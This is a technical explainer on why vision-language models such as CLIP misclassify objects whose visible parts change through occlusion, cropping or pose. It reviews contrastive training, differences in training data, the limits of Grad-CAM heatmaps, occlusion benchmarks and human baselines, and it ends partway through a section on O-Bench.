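# Why vision-language models fail when the visible parts of objects change, and whether causal intervention helps

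## How does a model like CLIP recognise an object, and what can change at test time?

A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text. The best known for recognising objects is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text on the web, and users can choose almost any set of categories after training. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP raised the best accuracy achieved without ImageNet's own labelled examples from 11.5% to 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

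CLIP's image encoder is also used as the vision component of chat models that answer questions about pictures. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still compares CLIP-family models in that role.

These models nevertheless mislabel objects that people recognise easily, such as an animal that is half hidden or in an unusual place. One explanation is that the model learned to rely on a cue that usually accompanies a class but is missing from the new image. Some researchers treat such cues as confounders (common causes of two variables, which make them correlate even if neither affects the other) and propose to correct for them with causal inference. Judging that proposal requires knowing how CLIP arrives at a label.

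### From captions to labels

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same size. Both vectors lie in one "shared embedding space". CLIP scales each vector to length one and can then compare any picture with any text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

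The image encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. A ViT's name gives the size of the network and of the patches. ViT-B/16 is a "base" network with patches 16 pixels wide, so it cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. ViT-L/14 is a larger network with patches 14 pixels wide.

Contrastive pre-training works on batches of N image-text pairs. The model computes the cosine of every image with every text, which fills a table of N × N entries. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and all the others to mismatches. For image i the loss is

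−log [ exp(s · cos(image i, text i)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(image i, text j)) ]

where s is a scale factor that the model learns and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. A second term does the same for each text across all the images, and the total loss averages the two. Lowering it moves true pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. The batches can be enormous: Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used 86,000 to 88,000 pairs at a time, so each image had one right text and more than 85,000 wrong ones.

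This loss includes no information about where an object begins or ends. If pasture in an image helps match the image with a caption about a cow, encoding the pasture lowers the loss, just as encoding the cow does.

Zero-shot classification reuses the same comparison. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the model picks the class whose description has the highest cosine with the image. (In practice, as Cherti and colleagues describe, one averages the embeddings of several phrasings per class.) A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities:

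P(class c | image) = exp(s · cos(image, text c)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(image, text k))

Suppose there are three classes and s = 100. The cosines below are invented but realistic in size. When Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP to filter English web data, they kept image-text pairs with a cosine of 0.28 or more.

| Description | Cosine, whole cow visible | Probability | Cosine, head hidden | Probability |
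| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a photo of a cow | 0.30 | 95.2% | 0.26 | 26.8% |
| a photo of a horse | 0.27 | 4.7% | 0.27 | 72.7% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.22 | 0.03% | 0.22 | 0.5% |

A fall of 0.04 in one cosine turns a confident right answer into a fairly confident wrong one. The confidence comes from the scale factor s. With s = 1, the first set of cosines would give 35%, 34% and 32%, and the ranking would be the same. The label therefore depends on small differences between the classes' cosines, so losing a cue can change the label even if that cue contributed little to the embedding.

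### Three families that differ mainly in their data

Many later comparisons set CLIP against OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. All three use the procedure above and come in the same ViT sizes. They differ mainly in how their makers chose the training pairs.

OpenAI built its WebImageText (WIT) dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of about 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. It released the model but not the data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications therefore use open datasets, most commonly the LAION family.

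OpenCLIP is open training code, and the name also refers to the models that Cherti and colleagues and others trained with it on LAION. To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues took images and their alt-text (the description a web page supplies for an image that cannot load) from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then discarded the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as poor matches. This removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs, and 2.32 billion of the remaining pairs were in English. OpenCLIP is therefore not fully independent of CLIP, because images that CLIP failed to match with their captions were less likely to reach the training set.

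MetaCLIP, introduced in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023), avoids that filter. It rebuilds OpenAI's query list from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, matches it against Common Crawl text, and applies the limit of 20,000. Web text covered the entries unevenly. Of the 500,000 entries, 114,000 had no match, while 16,000 accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The word "photo" alone matched 54 million times.

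The choice of data affects accuracy. For a ViT-B/32 that had processed 12.8 billion pairs (counting repeats), Xu and colleagues report these zero-shot results on ImageNet:

| Training data, about 400 million pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| English web text, no selection | 57.4% |
| LAION | 60.0% |
| Matched to the query list, no limit per entry | 60.8% |
| WIT (OpenAI) | 63.4% |
| MetaCLIP (matched, with the limit) | 65.5% |

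Only OpenAI can train on WIT, so the WIT figure presumably comes from OpenAI's released model. Small differences in training procedure may therefore affect the comparison, but probably not by much. When Cherti and colleagues varied the batch size, the main difference between their recipe and OpenAI's, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 0.5%. More data nearly closes the gap in overall accuracy. Their ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, scores 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's.

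Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on individual classes. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) took the absolute difference between two models' accuracies on each class and averaged it over the classes. On Places365-LT, a dataset of scenes, the average difference was 10.4 points between CLIP and OpenCLIP, 11.6 between CLIP and MetaCLIP, and 12.0 between OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. They attribute these gaps to the pre-training data. That seems largely right, though two models trained on identical data from different random starting points would also show some gap, because absolute differences don't cancel out when averaged.

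*Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the selection method to image-text pairs in languages other than English. *Perception Encoder* (2025) keeps contrastive training but improves the recipe, with better scaling on difficult test sets.

### Ways of adapting a model to a task

Zero-shot use leaves the model unchanged. When labelled examples are available, people usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data for one task. *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the common forms of fine-tuning.

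- A linear probe leaves the image encoder frozen and trains a simple classifier, one set of weights per class, on its embeddings.
- An adapter is a small trainable network added to a frozen model. Song and colleagues place it after the encoders; the version that Chen and colleagues use, AdaptFormer, sits inside the image encoder.
- Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written class descriptions with vectors learned from the examples. Visual prompt tuning inserts such vectors into the layers of the image encoder.
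- Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the image encoder, often with the text encoder frozen.

The light methods train very few parameters. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one of them updates 0.18 million, while full fine-tuning of the same ViT-B/16 updates 85.8 million. The model therefore keeps most of what it learned in pre-training, including any dependence on particular cues.

Fine-tuning can also add new dependences. Radford and colleagues found that a linear probe raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but did not raise its average accuracy on test sets that show the same classes in different kinds of images. Song and colleagues trained linear probes on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at fixed sites. The probes averaged 83.0% accuracy when trained on the site where they were tested and 60.2% when trained only on the other sites. When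 they fine-tuned the whole image encoder on half of the species and tested it at a new site, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 63.6% on those species but fell from 34.5% to 24.6% on the rest.

### Four changes that go under one name

These are all cases of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and its test data. The term covers changes that need quite different remedies.

Class frequencies may change while each class looks the same as before, which is called label shift. If the frequencies are known, this can be corrected exactly by multiplying each class's probability by its test frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if a model trained on nine cows for every yak gives an image 80% for cow and 20% for yak, and the two are equally common at test time, the corrected probabilities are 31% and 69%. Class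 frequencies in pre-training data are usually unknown, and their effect is less direct. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) contrasts common classes such as "T-shirt" with rare ones such as "barn spider" and finds only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it.

A background change replaces an object's surroundings but leaves the object unchanged. The wildlife camera images come close to this because the same species appears against different scenery at each site, but lighting and camera angle change too. The change in scenery alone would not reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the animal's pixels.

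The visible parts of the object may change because another object hides some of it (partial occlusion), the frame cuts it off, or it has turned. The image then contains less information about the class, or different information. Even an ideal classifier would make some errors when only a cow's flank is visible, so a drop in accuracy under occlusion does not by itself prove that a model relied too much on one part.

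Image style may also change, from photographs to sketches, cartoons or sculptures. These mostly keep an object's outline and parts but may lose its texture and colour. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (for "renditions") test how well models recognise objects across such changes.

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes largely from test sets that mix these changes or concern style, but its robustness varies across the other kinds of change. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained without text, using ImageNet photographs labelled for what is unusual about each one. It tested whether each model did better on each factor than its overall accuracy would predict. By this measure, CLIP models were more robust than the others on six of ten factors, including texture, colour and shape. They followed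 the same trend as the other models on background, and were less robust on pose and partial view, which change the visible parts of the object. These are comparisons at equal overall accuracy, so a strong CLIP model may still beat a weak conventional one on partly visible objects. Robustness also varied with the training data, with models trained on WIT more robust to background and pose, and those trained on LAION more robust to shape.

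### Grass behind the cow, and the cow's head

Two kinds of cue can produce these failures. Grass is a spurious cue for "cow" because it appears with cows in the training images but need not do so elsewhere. The cow's head is a real feature of the class, but only part of what makes a cow recognisable. Chen and colleagues call this second kind of cue an incomplete semantic factor, and give the example of a model that represents "dog" mainly by the dog's head. In their account, such a feature does harm because it can be enough to separate the class from all others in the training set, and training then does little to make the model learn the remaining features.

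Grass and a cow's head may work equally well as cues in training, but they fail differently at test time. A model that depends on grass will miss a cow on a beach and may also label a horse in a meadow as a cow. A model that depends on the head will miss a cow whose head is behind a tree, but when it does find a cow's head it will nearly always be right. Ideally, the first model would learn to ignore the grass, but ignoring the head would make the second model worse, and it needs to learn the flank, legs and tail as well. A method that treats both cues as contamination therefore needs a justification for removing the head.

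Training on 400 million pairs does not necessarily stop a model from relying on spurious cues, even though the pairs surely include cows on beaches and cows without visible heads. If people photograph cows mostly on grass, a larger sample of their photographs will still show cows mostly on grass. Zero-shot use should help, because a model that has never trained on a task's data cannot pick up patterns peculiar to that data. Radford and colleagues made this argument, but cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious cues that its pre-training data and the test data share.

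Why does a model trained on so much data still depend on such cues, and can causal reasoning remove that dependence? The causal proposals would replace P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an observed image, with P(Y|do(X)), the effect of the image on the label. Whether that helps depends first on whether models trained on different data rely on different parts of the same object.

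## What is the evidence that one model looks at the head and another at the body?

The claim comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP on datasets where some classes have more than 100 training images and others fewer than 20. They picked three images at random, each from a different rare class, and drew heatmaps meant to show which regions drove each model's prediction. For the picture of a dog, OpenCLIP's heatmap was brightest on the head and MetaCLIP's on the body. The researchers inferred that MetaCLIP would be more likely to mislabel a dog whose body is hidden.

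Chen and colleagues then tested four images from the same class. OpenCLIP tended to be less confident when the dog's head was hidden and more confident when the body was hidden and the head was visible. MetaCLIP was more sensitive to the body. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so they attribute the difference to what each model kept from unbalanced pre-training data. Their remedy, averaging the predictions of all three models, assumes that the models rely on different parts.

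So there are two kinds of evidence, heatmaps and hidden parts, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Chen and colleagues used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A layer in these networks outputs a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern, such as fur or a curved edge, is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM combines the maps of one late layer in four steps.

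1. Choose a class and take the network's score y for it, before the softmax.
2. For every cell (i, j) of every map Aᵏ, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of the map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

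The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales its values. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. A vision transformer has no convolutional maps at that depth, so users arrange its patch vectors in a grid, which for ViT-B/16 is also 14 × 14. The method is popular because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas covering up regions one at a time needs a new forward pass for each.

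### What the heatmap leaves open

The weak point is step 3. Suppose a map for fur has the value 1 on the dog's head and 1 on its body, and the later layers use the fur on the head (gradient 2) but not the fur on the body (gradient 0). Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 1 and applies that weight everywhere, so the head and body come out equally bright. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which here gives 2 for the head and 0 for the body.

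*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows this error in practice, using a convolutional network trained on ImageNet with some connections fixed at zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The test used 200 composite pictures, each with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same class in the strip it could not. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip, which held about 22% of the heatmap's magnitude (the Euclidean norm of the strip divided by that of the whole heatmap). An evenly bright heatmap would have scored 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the right region but also highlighted an animal that had no influence on the answer. HiResCAM scored zero on the same measure.

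Grad-CAM also does poorly on CLIP. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) replaced the pixels of ImageNet photographs with noise, starting with those brightest in a heatmap, and tracked the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16. If a heatmap finds the regions that matter, accuracy should fall quickly and the area under the curve should be small. Grad-CAM's area was 0.342, hardly better than the 0.383 for the model's raw attention weights. Their own method, which blocks groups of patches and measures how far the cosine similarity between image and text falls, reached 0.181. Their method has some advantage because both it and the test use masking, but the gap is large. Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed Grad-CAM, had compared it with maps made by covering patches of the image and found a rank correlation of only 0.254 over 2,510 images.

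Comparisons like the one between OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP have two further problems. *CASE* (2025) finds that many methods of this family produce nearly identical heatmaps for different class labels. The dog's body may therefore be as bright on the heatmap for "wolf" as on the one for "dog", in which case its brightness does not explain why the model chose "dog". The software also rescales each heatmap separately, so the brightest region looks equally bright however much the score depended on it.

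Heatmaps can also fail to show differences between models. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) added noise to either the object or the background and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Models differed widely in which of the two reduced their accuracy more, yet their Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with the object to a similar degree.

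### Why hiding a part is a stronger test

Saying that a model depends on the head means that its output changes when the head is hidden, so hiding parts tests this directly. Researchers who evaluate heatmaps use the results of this test as the reference. *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of computer-generated birds with five parts each, scores an explanation by how well its ranking of the parts matches the change in the class score when each part is removed.

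A small example shows what this test can reveal. Let h be 1 if the dog's head is visible and 0 if not, and define b the same way for its body. Model A gives "dog" a logit of 4h + b − 2, where a logit is a score that 1/(1 + e^−logit) turns into a probability. Model B swaps the weights, giving h + 4b − 2. Model C needs at least one part to be visible, and either is enough.

| Visible | A: 4h + b − 2 | B: h + 4b − 2 | C: 5·max(h, b) − 2 |
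| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head and body | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head only | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Body only | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The three models are indistinguishable on photographs of whole dogs, so more ordinary test data won't separate them. Adding photographs with hidden parts doesn't separate A from B unless the results are broken down by hidden part. If 10% of the test images hide the head and another 10% hide the body, A and B both score 90%, even though they fail on different images. The same problem arises with the models that Chen and colleagues trained. On the rarest classes of ImageNet-LT (a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes), fine-tuned OpenCLIP scores 71.7% and fine-tuned MetaCLIP 72.6%. The two models could have opposite preferences or no preference and still get these scores.

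The opposite mistake is possible with Model C. Hiding its head cue changes nothing, which could be mistaken for evidence that it ignores heads, but a head alone is enough for it. A good test therefore both hides the part and shows it by itself. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) does this with four networks that identify people from whole-body images. Obscuring the face lowered accuracy for all four on most measures, and the networks could also recognise people to some degree from cropped faces alone. Together, these results show that the networks use the face but don't need it.

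Masking part of an image with a grey or black patch adds edges and colours that the model may react to, and Agarwal and colleagues note that results often change with the choice of filling. Instead of painting over pixels, they set attention to the chosen patches to zero in every layer of the transformer, so the rest of the network receives nothing from them. A dog's body also usually takes up more of the picture than its head, so hiding the body removes more information of every kind. A fair comparison would also hide patches of equal area.

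### How far four images go

The four occlusion images are better evidence than the heatmaps, and they test a prediction that the heatmaps suggested. But a drop in OpenCLIP's confidence when the head is hidden is not enough to support the claim. Heads may be the most informative part of a dog, in which case every good classifier would lose confidence without them. A crossover like the one between A and B in the table would support the claim. A loses 0.68 when the head is hidden and 0.07 when the body is hidden, and B shows the reverse. Chen and colleagues describe such a crossover, but only in one class, and four images are too few to distinguish it from ordinary variation between photographs in pose, lighting and breed.

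OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP also differ in more than the part they prefer. They were pre-trained on different images, and they may differ in how confident they are in general. Fine-tuning on a rare class adds random variation, since the new layers start from random values and have few examples to learn from. Fine-tuning OpenCLIP several times from different starting points would show how much its preference varies between runs. If some runs favoured the head and others the body, pre-training could not be the explanation.

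Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, using a small network (ResNet-32) trained from scratch rather than CLIP. They generated pictures of six classes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using prompts such as "a photo of a {class name}'s {head or tail}". One training set had equal numbers of both parts, and the other had 90 pictures of one part and 10 of the other per class. The network trained on equal numbers did about as well on a balanced test set as on a 90-to-10 one, while the network trained on the skewed set did worse on the balanced test. So a skew in training can make a network worse at classifying pictures of the rarer part, which is unsurprising given that it had only 10 examples to learn from. The experiment does not show whether OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP have opposite skews for dogs.

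I could easily overstate my reading in either direction, so it helps to look at results from studies that mask parts of objects in thousands of images.

### Larger tests with annotated parts

Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10 for this purpose, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes (such as dog, deer, bird, truck and ship). The photographs have hand-drawn outlines of the object and of features such as ears, horns, beak, tail, wings and wheels. They trained a linear probe on each pre-trained network, including four CLIP models from OpenAI, then greyed out one feature at a time in the roughly 5,300 test images.

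Accuracy fell by less than 1% for most combinations of model and feature. CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder lost the most, about 3.5% on average. The features are informative, since a linear classifier given only a list of which of the 18 annotated attributes are present identifies the class 93.3% of the time, but the networks evidently had enough other evidence to classify the images.

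This counts against the idea that CLIP generally relies on one small feature to recognize an object. It is weaker evidence about whether models look at heads or bodies. Greying out the ears leaves the eyes and muzzle visible, and the grey patch keeps the ear's outline. The ten classes are also easy to tell apart. Almost any remaining part of a dog distinguishes it from a truck, whereas ImageNet-LT requires the model to tell one breed from another. An average over images can also hide a strong dependence in a single class, and accuracy can stay the same while confidence falls.

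Other studies use annotated or removed parts to answer a different question. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tests whether CLIP can name the part of an object in a given region, and finds that it does this much worse than a chat model built on the same image encoder. But a model could depend on a part without being able to name it, just as a person may recognise a bird by a feature they can't name.

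*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in design. Luo and colleagues removed exactly one essential part from the object in real photographs, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, to make 452 pairs of original and edited images. They asked nine current chat models whether that part was visible. The models were right on 94 to 100% of the originals but only 40 to 70% of the edited images (47% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash), compared with 98% for human annotators on the edited images. The models often answered as though the object were complete, which suggests that they can recognise it without the part. But Luo and colleagues did not ask what the object was, so the figures do not measure that directly.

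The annotations for a proper head-and-body test now exist. PartImageNet outlined parts in about 24,000 images from 158 ImageNet categories. Its successor, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers all 1,000 categories, with 100 images each and more than 406,000 part outlines. For most four-legged animals the parts are head, body, foot and tail. Li and colleagues use the outlines mainly to train more robust classifiers, but researchers could also use them to hide the head or the body in thousands of dog photographs and compare OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP on each. All the annotated photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so a test of models fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT would have to leave out any photographs those models had trained on.

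## How much does partial occlusion reduce accuracy?

Most occlusion studies cover part of a picture without regard to which part of the object lies underneath, so they measure how much accuracy falls but not whether a model relies more on heads or bodies. The drop depends heavily on what covers the picture. One strong CLIP model correctly identifies 81% of vehicles in clear photographs, about 59% when vertical bars cover about 80% of the picture, and only about 21% when simulated rain covers 80%.

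These figures measure how well models name an object. Noticing that part of it is hidden and working out what the hidden part looks like are separate abilities. CLIP's zero-shot labels test only naming, so most of the evidence on the other two abilities comes from chat models.

### Vehicles behind snow, bars and a sliding block

The vehicle figures come from van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, a study by the Dutch research institute TNO. They collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle, set aside 20 per class for training and validation, and tested on the rest. Five of the classes are very similar-looking tanks, which makes the test harder than the ten-class one by Moayeri and colleagues.

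The researchers covered each test image with grey pixels in five patterns, from 0 to 100% of the image in steps of 5%.

- A sliding block advances from left to right, as if the vehicle were passing behind a building.
- Six evenly spaced vertical bars grow wider.
- A grid divides the image into 10 × 10 cells and covers random cells.
- Rain consists of near-vertical streaks.
- Snow consists of dots 1 to 3 pixels across.

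For each pattern they summarised the accuracy curve as a normalised area. With Aᵢ for the accuracy at step i and A₀ for the accuracy on clear images, the score is

(1/A₀) · (1/20) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2, for i from 0 to 19

Dividing the sum by 20 gives the average height of the curve, and dividing that by A₀ gives the average as a share of the starting accuracy. A model that never lost accuracy would score 100%, but this is impossible in practice because nothing is visible at full coverage.

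They tested nine pre-trained models: three from OpenAI, three trained with a cheaper recipe called CLIPA, and three from the Perception Encoder family (PE-Core). Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy, clear images | Block score | Bars score | Grid score | Rain score | Snow score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI RN50x4 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 32.6% | 38.2% |
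| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | 55.6% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 69.0% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| PE-Core ViT-L/14 | 81.0% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| PE-Core ViT-G/14 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

The two OpenAI models are the best pair to compare because they have the same accuracy on clear images. They do about equally well behind the sliding block, but in snow the transformer keeps 60.0% of its accuracy and the convolutional network keeps only 38.2%. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that the transformer does better in snow because it can compare patches across the whole image from its first layer, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and so mixes the specks into everything it computes later. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

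On average, large covered regions reduced accuracy less than fine specks did. They report that this held in every experiment, but ViT-B/16 scored lower behind bars than in snow. They ran each test once, on roughly 30 photographs per class, so differences of two or three points mean little.

### What the score leaves out

Because the score divides by A₀, it doesn't reflect how accurate the model was to begin with. PE-Core ViT-L/14 and OpenAI's ViT-B/16 have almost the same snow score, but their average accuracies over all levels of snow are 49% and 21%, respectively (each score multiplied by the model's accuracy on clear images). Lucky guesses also raise the scores of weak models more. Random guessing among 18 classes is right 5.6% of the time, which is 16% of ViT-B/16's starting accuracy but only 6% of PE-Core ViT-G/14's.

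This matters most for the study's result on fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned CLIPA ViT-L/14 on 16 photographs per class, either by training a linear probe or by updating the whole model. The probe raised accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 84.0% (the abstract gives 88.0%, but the results table and text give 84.0%). Its snow score fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, which looks like a severe loss of robustness. The last two columns below show each score multiplied by the starting accuracy.

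| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | Accuracy, clear images | Snow score | Average accuracy, snow | Average accuracy, sliding block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 62.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 70.3% |

Averaged over all levels of snow, the probe is as accurate as the zero-shot model, and when a sliding block covers part of the image, it is about 20 points more accurate. The fall in its score therefore mostly reflects its higher starting point, as van Woerden and colleagues partly acknowledge. But the probe is weaker when snow covers 30% of the image, scoring 43.1% against the zero-shot model's 49.1%. The fully fine-tuned model matches or beats the zero-shot model at every level of snow.

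### Why specks can do more damage than a missing part

Chen and colleagues' account predicts that a model will be less accurate when the one part it relies on is hidden. The sliding block roughly tests the strictest version of that account, in which a model recognises each vehicle by a single part, such as the turret, and guesses at random once the block has covered it. If that part lies left of centre as often as right of it, the model would keep its full accuracy for half the block's range on average. Including lucky guesses, the nine models would then score between 53% and 59%, but they actually score between 69% and 79%.

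So these models can usually name a vehicle from what the block has not yet covered, which could be another part of the vehicle or the background, since the test leaves some of it in view. A few classes could still depend on one part, because the result is an average over 18 classes. But dependence on a single part does not explain well how CLIP generally fails under occlusion.

Specks of snow probably reduce accuracy by corrupting almost every patch of the image, rather than by hiding whole parts of the vehicle. An image 224 pixels wide contains 16 columns of 14-pixel patches. A block over 30% of it leaves 11 columns untouched, and a transformer can work from those. Snow over 30% of the same image turns about 59 of the 196 pixels in the average patch grey, so the model has no clean view of any part of the vehicle. The grid results support this explanation. The grid's cells are scattered like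 snow, but at about 22 pixels wide they are larger than a patch, and for most of the models the grid score is closer to the block score than to the snow score.

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, because it varied the size of the covering squares while keeping the covered area fixed. It tested Swin, a transformer with 4-pixel patches trained on ImageNet labels rather than captions. Squares of 4 pixels or less lowered Swin's accuracy well below that of people looking at the same kinds of image, but with 16-pixel squares it did about as well as they did. Only five people took part, each labelling 50 images, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

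Foliage is a common example of fine cover. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) moved a grey cartoon ape behind a screen of random triangles and asked CLIP ViT-B/32 to choose among 24 labels. CLIP failed once the triangles covered more than about 30% of the ape, and at about 90% cover it was right 2.0% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers aligned the frames of each video to keep the ape still and then averaged them, CLIP was right 70.0% of the time at about 90% cover and always right at the lower levels of cover.

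Both tests used the same CLIP model, but it received more information in the one that gave 70.0%. At the highest density, about 84% of the ape was visible in at least one frame, so the 70.0% is not an estimate of what a better model could achieve from a single frame. All 300 videos show the same drawing, so the 2.0% is also a poor estimate for objects in general.

### How much of the loss could a better model avoid?

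Some loss of accuracy under occlusion is unavoidable, so a model's drop should be judged against a baseline. Kassaw and colleagues used human performance as the baseline. They cropped animals, people and other objects from videos containing real occlusion, fine-tuned several ImageNet classifiers on only the unobstructed crops, and compared them with 20 volunteers (leaving out two whose answers were unusually poor).

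| Hidden share of the object | Best classifier (Swin) | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Up to 50% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| More than 50% | 77.2% | 80.0% |

Heavy occlusion lowered the classifier's accuracy by 17 points and people's by 15. If people are about as accurate as an ideal classifier would be, most of the loss comes from missing information, and better training could recover only a few points. There was more room for improvement with fine cover, since at the heaviest level people's lead over Swin was about 9 points larger behind grids and slanted lines than behind solid boxes. None of these classifiers was a CLIP model, so the comparison shows only that a loss of this size doesn't necessarily mean a model relies on bad cues.

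The same study gives a reason for caution about painted masks like those in the vehicle test. On its full test set, Swin's accuracy was 75.8% when white boxes covered more than half of an object, but 59.7% when real obstructions did. Some of that difference arises because the real cases include many small and blurred objects. Heavy occlusion reduced accuracy much less on the subset used for the human comparison, which excluded those objects. The models ranked in nearly the same order under real and artificial occlusion, so painted masks seem adequate for judging which of two models handles occlusion better, but not for estimating how much accuracy either will lose in use. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) had already warned that coping with plain masks does not imply coping with real obstructions.

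*Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on photographed objects partly hidden by real obstructions. Yun and Yang cut out the visible part of each object, placed it on a white background and had CLIP choose among 80 categories. CLIP was right 34.0% of the time when the visible part was in one piece and 21.1% when it was in several. The two sets contain different objects, and there is no matching score for whole objects, so neither figure measures how much occlusion reduces accuracy.

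An image generator called pix2gestalt raised CLIP's accuracy to 43.4% and 31.2% by painting in the missing portion of each object. It receives the picture and an outline of the visible portion but no class name, so the visible pieces contained useful information that CLIP alone had not used. Yun and Yang's method reached 45.1% and 40.0%, but it first uses a chat model to identify the object and prompt the generator, so some of the extra gain may come from the chat model's recognition and not CLIP's.

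Turning an object can reduce accuracy more than covering part of it. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on computer models of objects in 55 categories, each rendered from 144 directions. Placing random squares over some of the views, each covering a ninth of the picture, lowered average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.0 points. Accuracy was 40.1 points higher from the best direction for a category than from the average direction. CLIP averaged only 23.8% on these renderings, so even 5 points is about a fifth of its accuracy. Picking the best of 144 directions after the fact exaggerates the benefit somewhat, but viewpoint still mattered far more than a square of that size.

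### Do chat models notice that part of an object is hidden?

A model can identify a truck without registering that a wall hides its rear wheels. To test abilities other than naming objects, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, built O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. They took photographs of fully visible objects and pasted a generated object into the foreground, often in front of the original object, so they knew exactly what was hidden. They discarded any image in which the original object was no longer recognisable.

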